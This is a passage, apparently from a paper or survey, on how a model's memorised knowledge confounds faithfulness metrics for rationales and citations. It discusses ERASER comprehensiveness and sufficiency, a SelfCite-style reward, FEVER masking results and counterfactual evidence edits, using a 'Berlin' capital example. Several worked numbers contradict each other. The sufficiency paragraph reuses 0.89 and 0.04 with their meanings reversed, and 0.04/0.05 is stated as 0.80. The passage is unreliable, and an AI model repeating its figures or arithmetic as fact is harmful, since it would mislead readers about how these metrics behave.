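With the passage about the capital as the rationale, the comprehensiveness score is 0.89 for the model that has not memorized the answer and only 0.04 for the one that has. The low score doesn't prove that the second model did not use the passage, because it may have copied "Berlin" from there and used its memorized answer only when the passage was missing.

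The sufficiency score has the opposite problem. With the night-life passage as the rationale, the score is a poor 0.89 for the model that has not memorized the answer, but a nearly perfect 0.04 for the one that has. Quote-only has the same weakness, because its guarantee covers only the text the predictor receives, not what it has memorized. If that text is only a quotation about night-life, the predictor can still answer "Berlin" from memory.

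Carton and colleagues' normalisation helps here because it compares the scores with those for an empty text. For the model that can predict the answer without the text, all the text adds only 0.05 to the probability, so the normalised comprehensiveness score is 0.04/0.05, or 0.80. But small errors in the probabilities change this score a lot. If the probability with the night-life passage were 0.97 instead of 0.95, the score would fall to 0.40.

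Stored knowledge can also weaken training. *SelfCite* (2025) rewards a model for citations that do well on close relatives of the two ERASER scores. The probability with the full text cancels out, as it did in Hsia and colleagues' calculation, which leaves

reward = log p(statement | cited sentences) − log p(statement | remaining sentences)

For the capital passage, the reward is 2.28 if the model cannot answer without the passage and 0.04 if it can. The reward therefore barely differs between good and bad citations for facts the model can supply without the passage.

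Banerjee and colleagues' results show low comprehensiveness on FEVER, 0.271 and 0.201. This may be because the models already knew many of the facts, since the claims come from Wikipedia. Telltale phrases in some of the claims, or a model's default label, could also explain it. When Fayyaz and colleagues masked every word of the FEVER inputs, their fine-tuned models still kept 70% to 81% of their labels. A default label is the more likely explanation there, because a model can't recall a fact about a claim it hasn't received.

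A researcher can separate some of these causes by changing the evidence instead of deleting it. Wallat and colleagues propose that if the relevant information in a cited passage changes, the model should either change its answer or rely on something else, such as another passage or its memory. If the passage named Bonn as the capital and the model answered "Bonn", the passage would have affected that answer. This would still not show whether the model got "Berlin" from the original passage or from its memory when the two agreed.

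The facts a model has stored matter less when the answer depends on a document it has never seen, such as a confidential death report. Even then, the model can learn which answers are common. On ContractNLI, giving each of the 17 statements its most common answer, without reading the contract, is correct 65.9% of the time.
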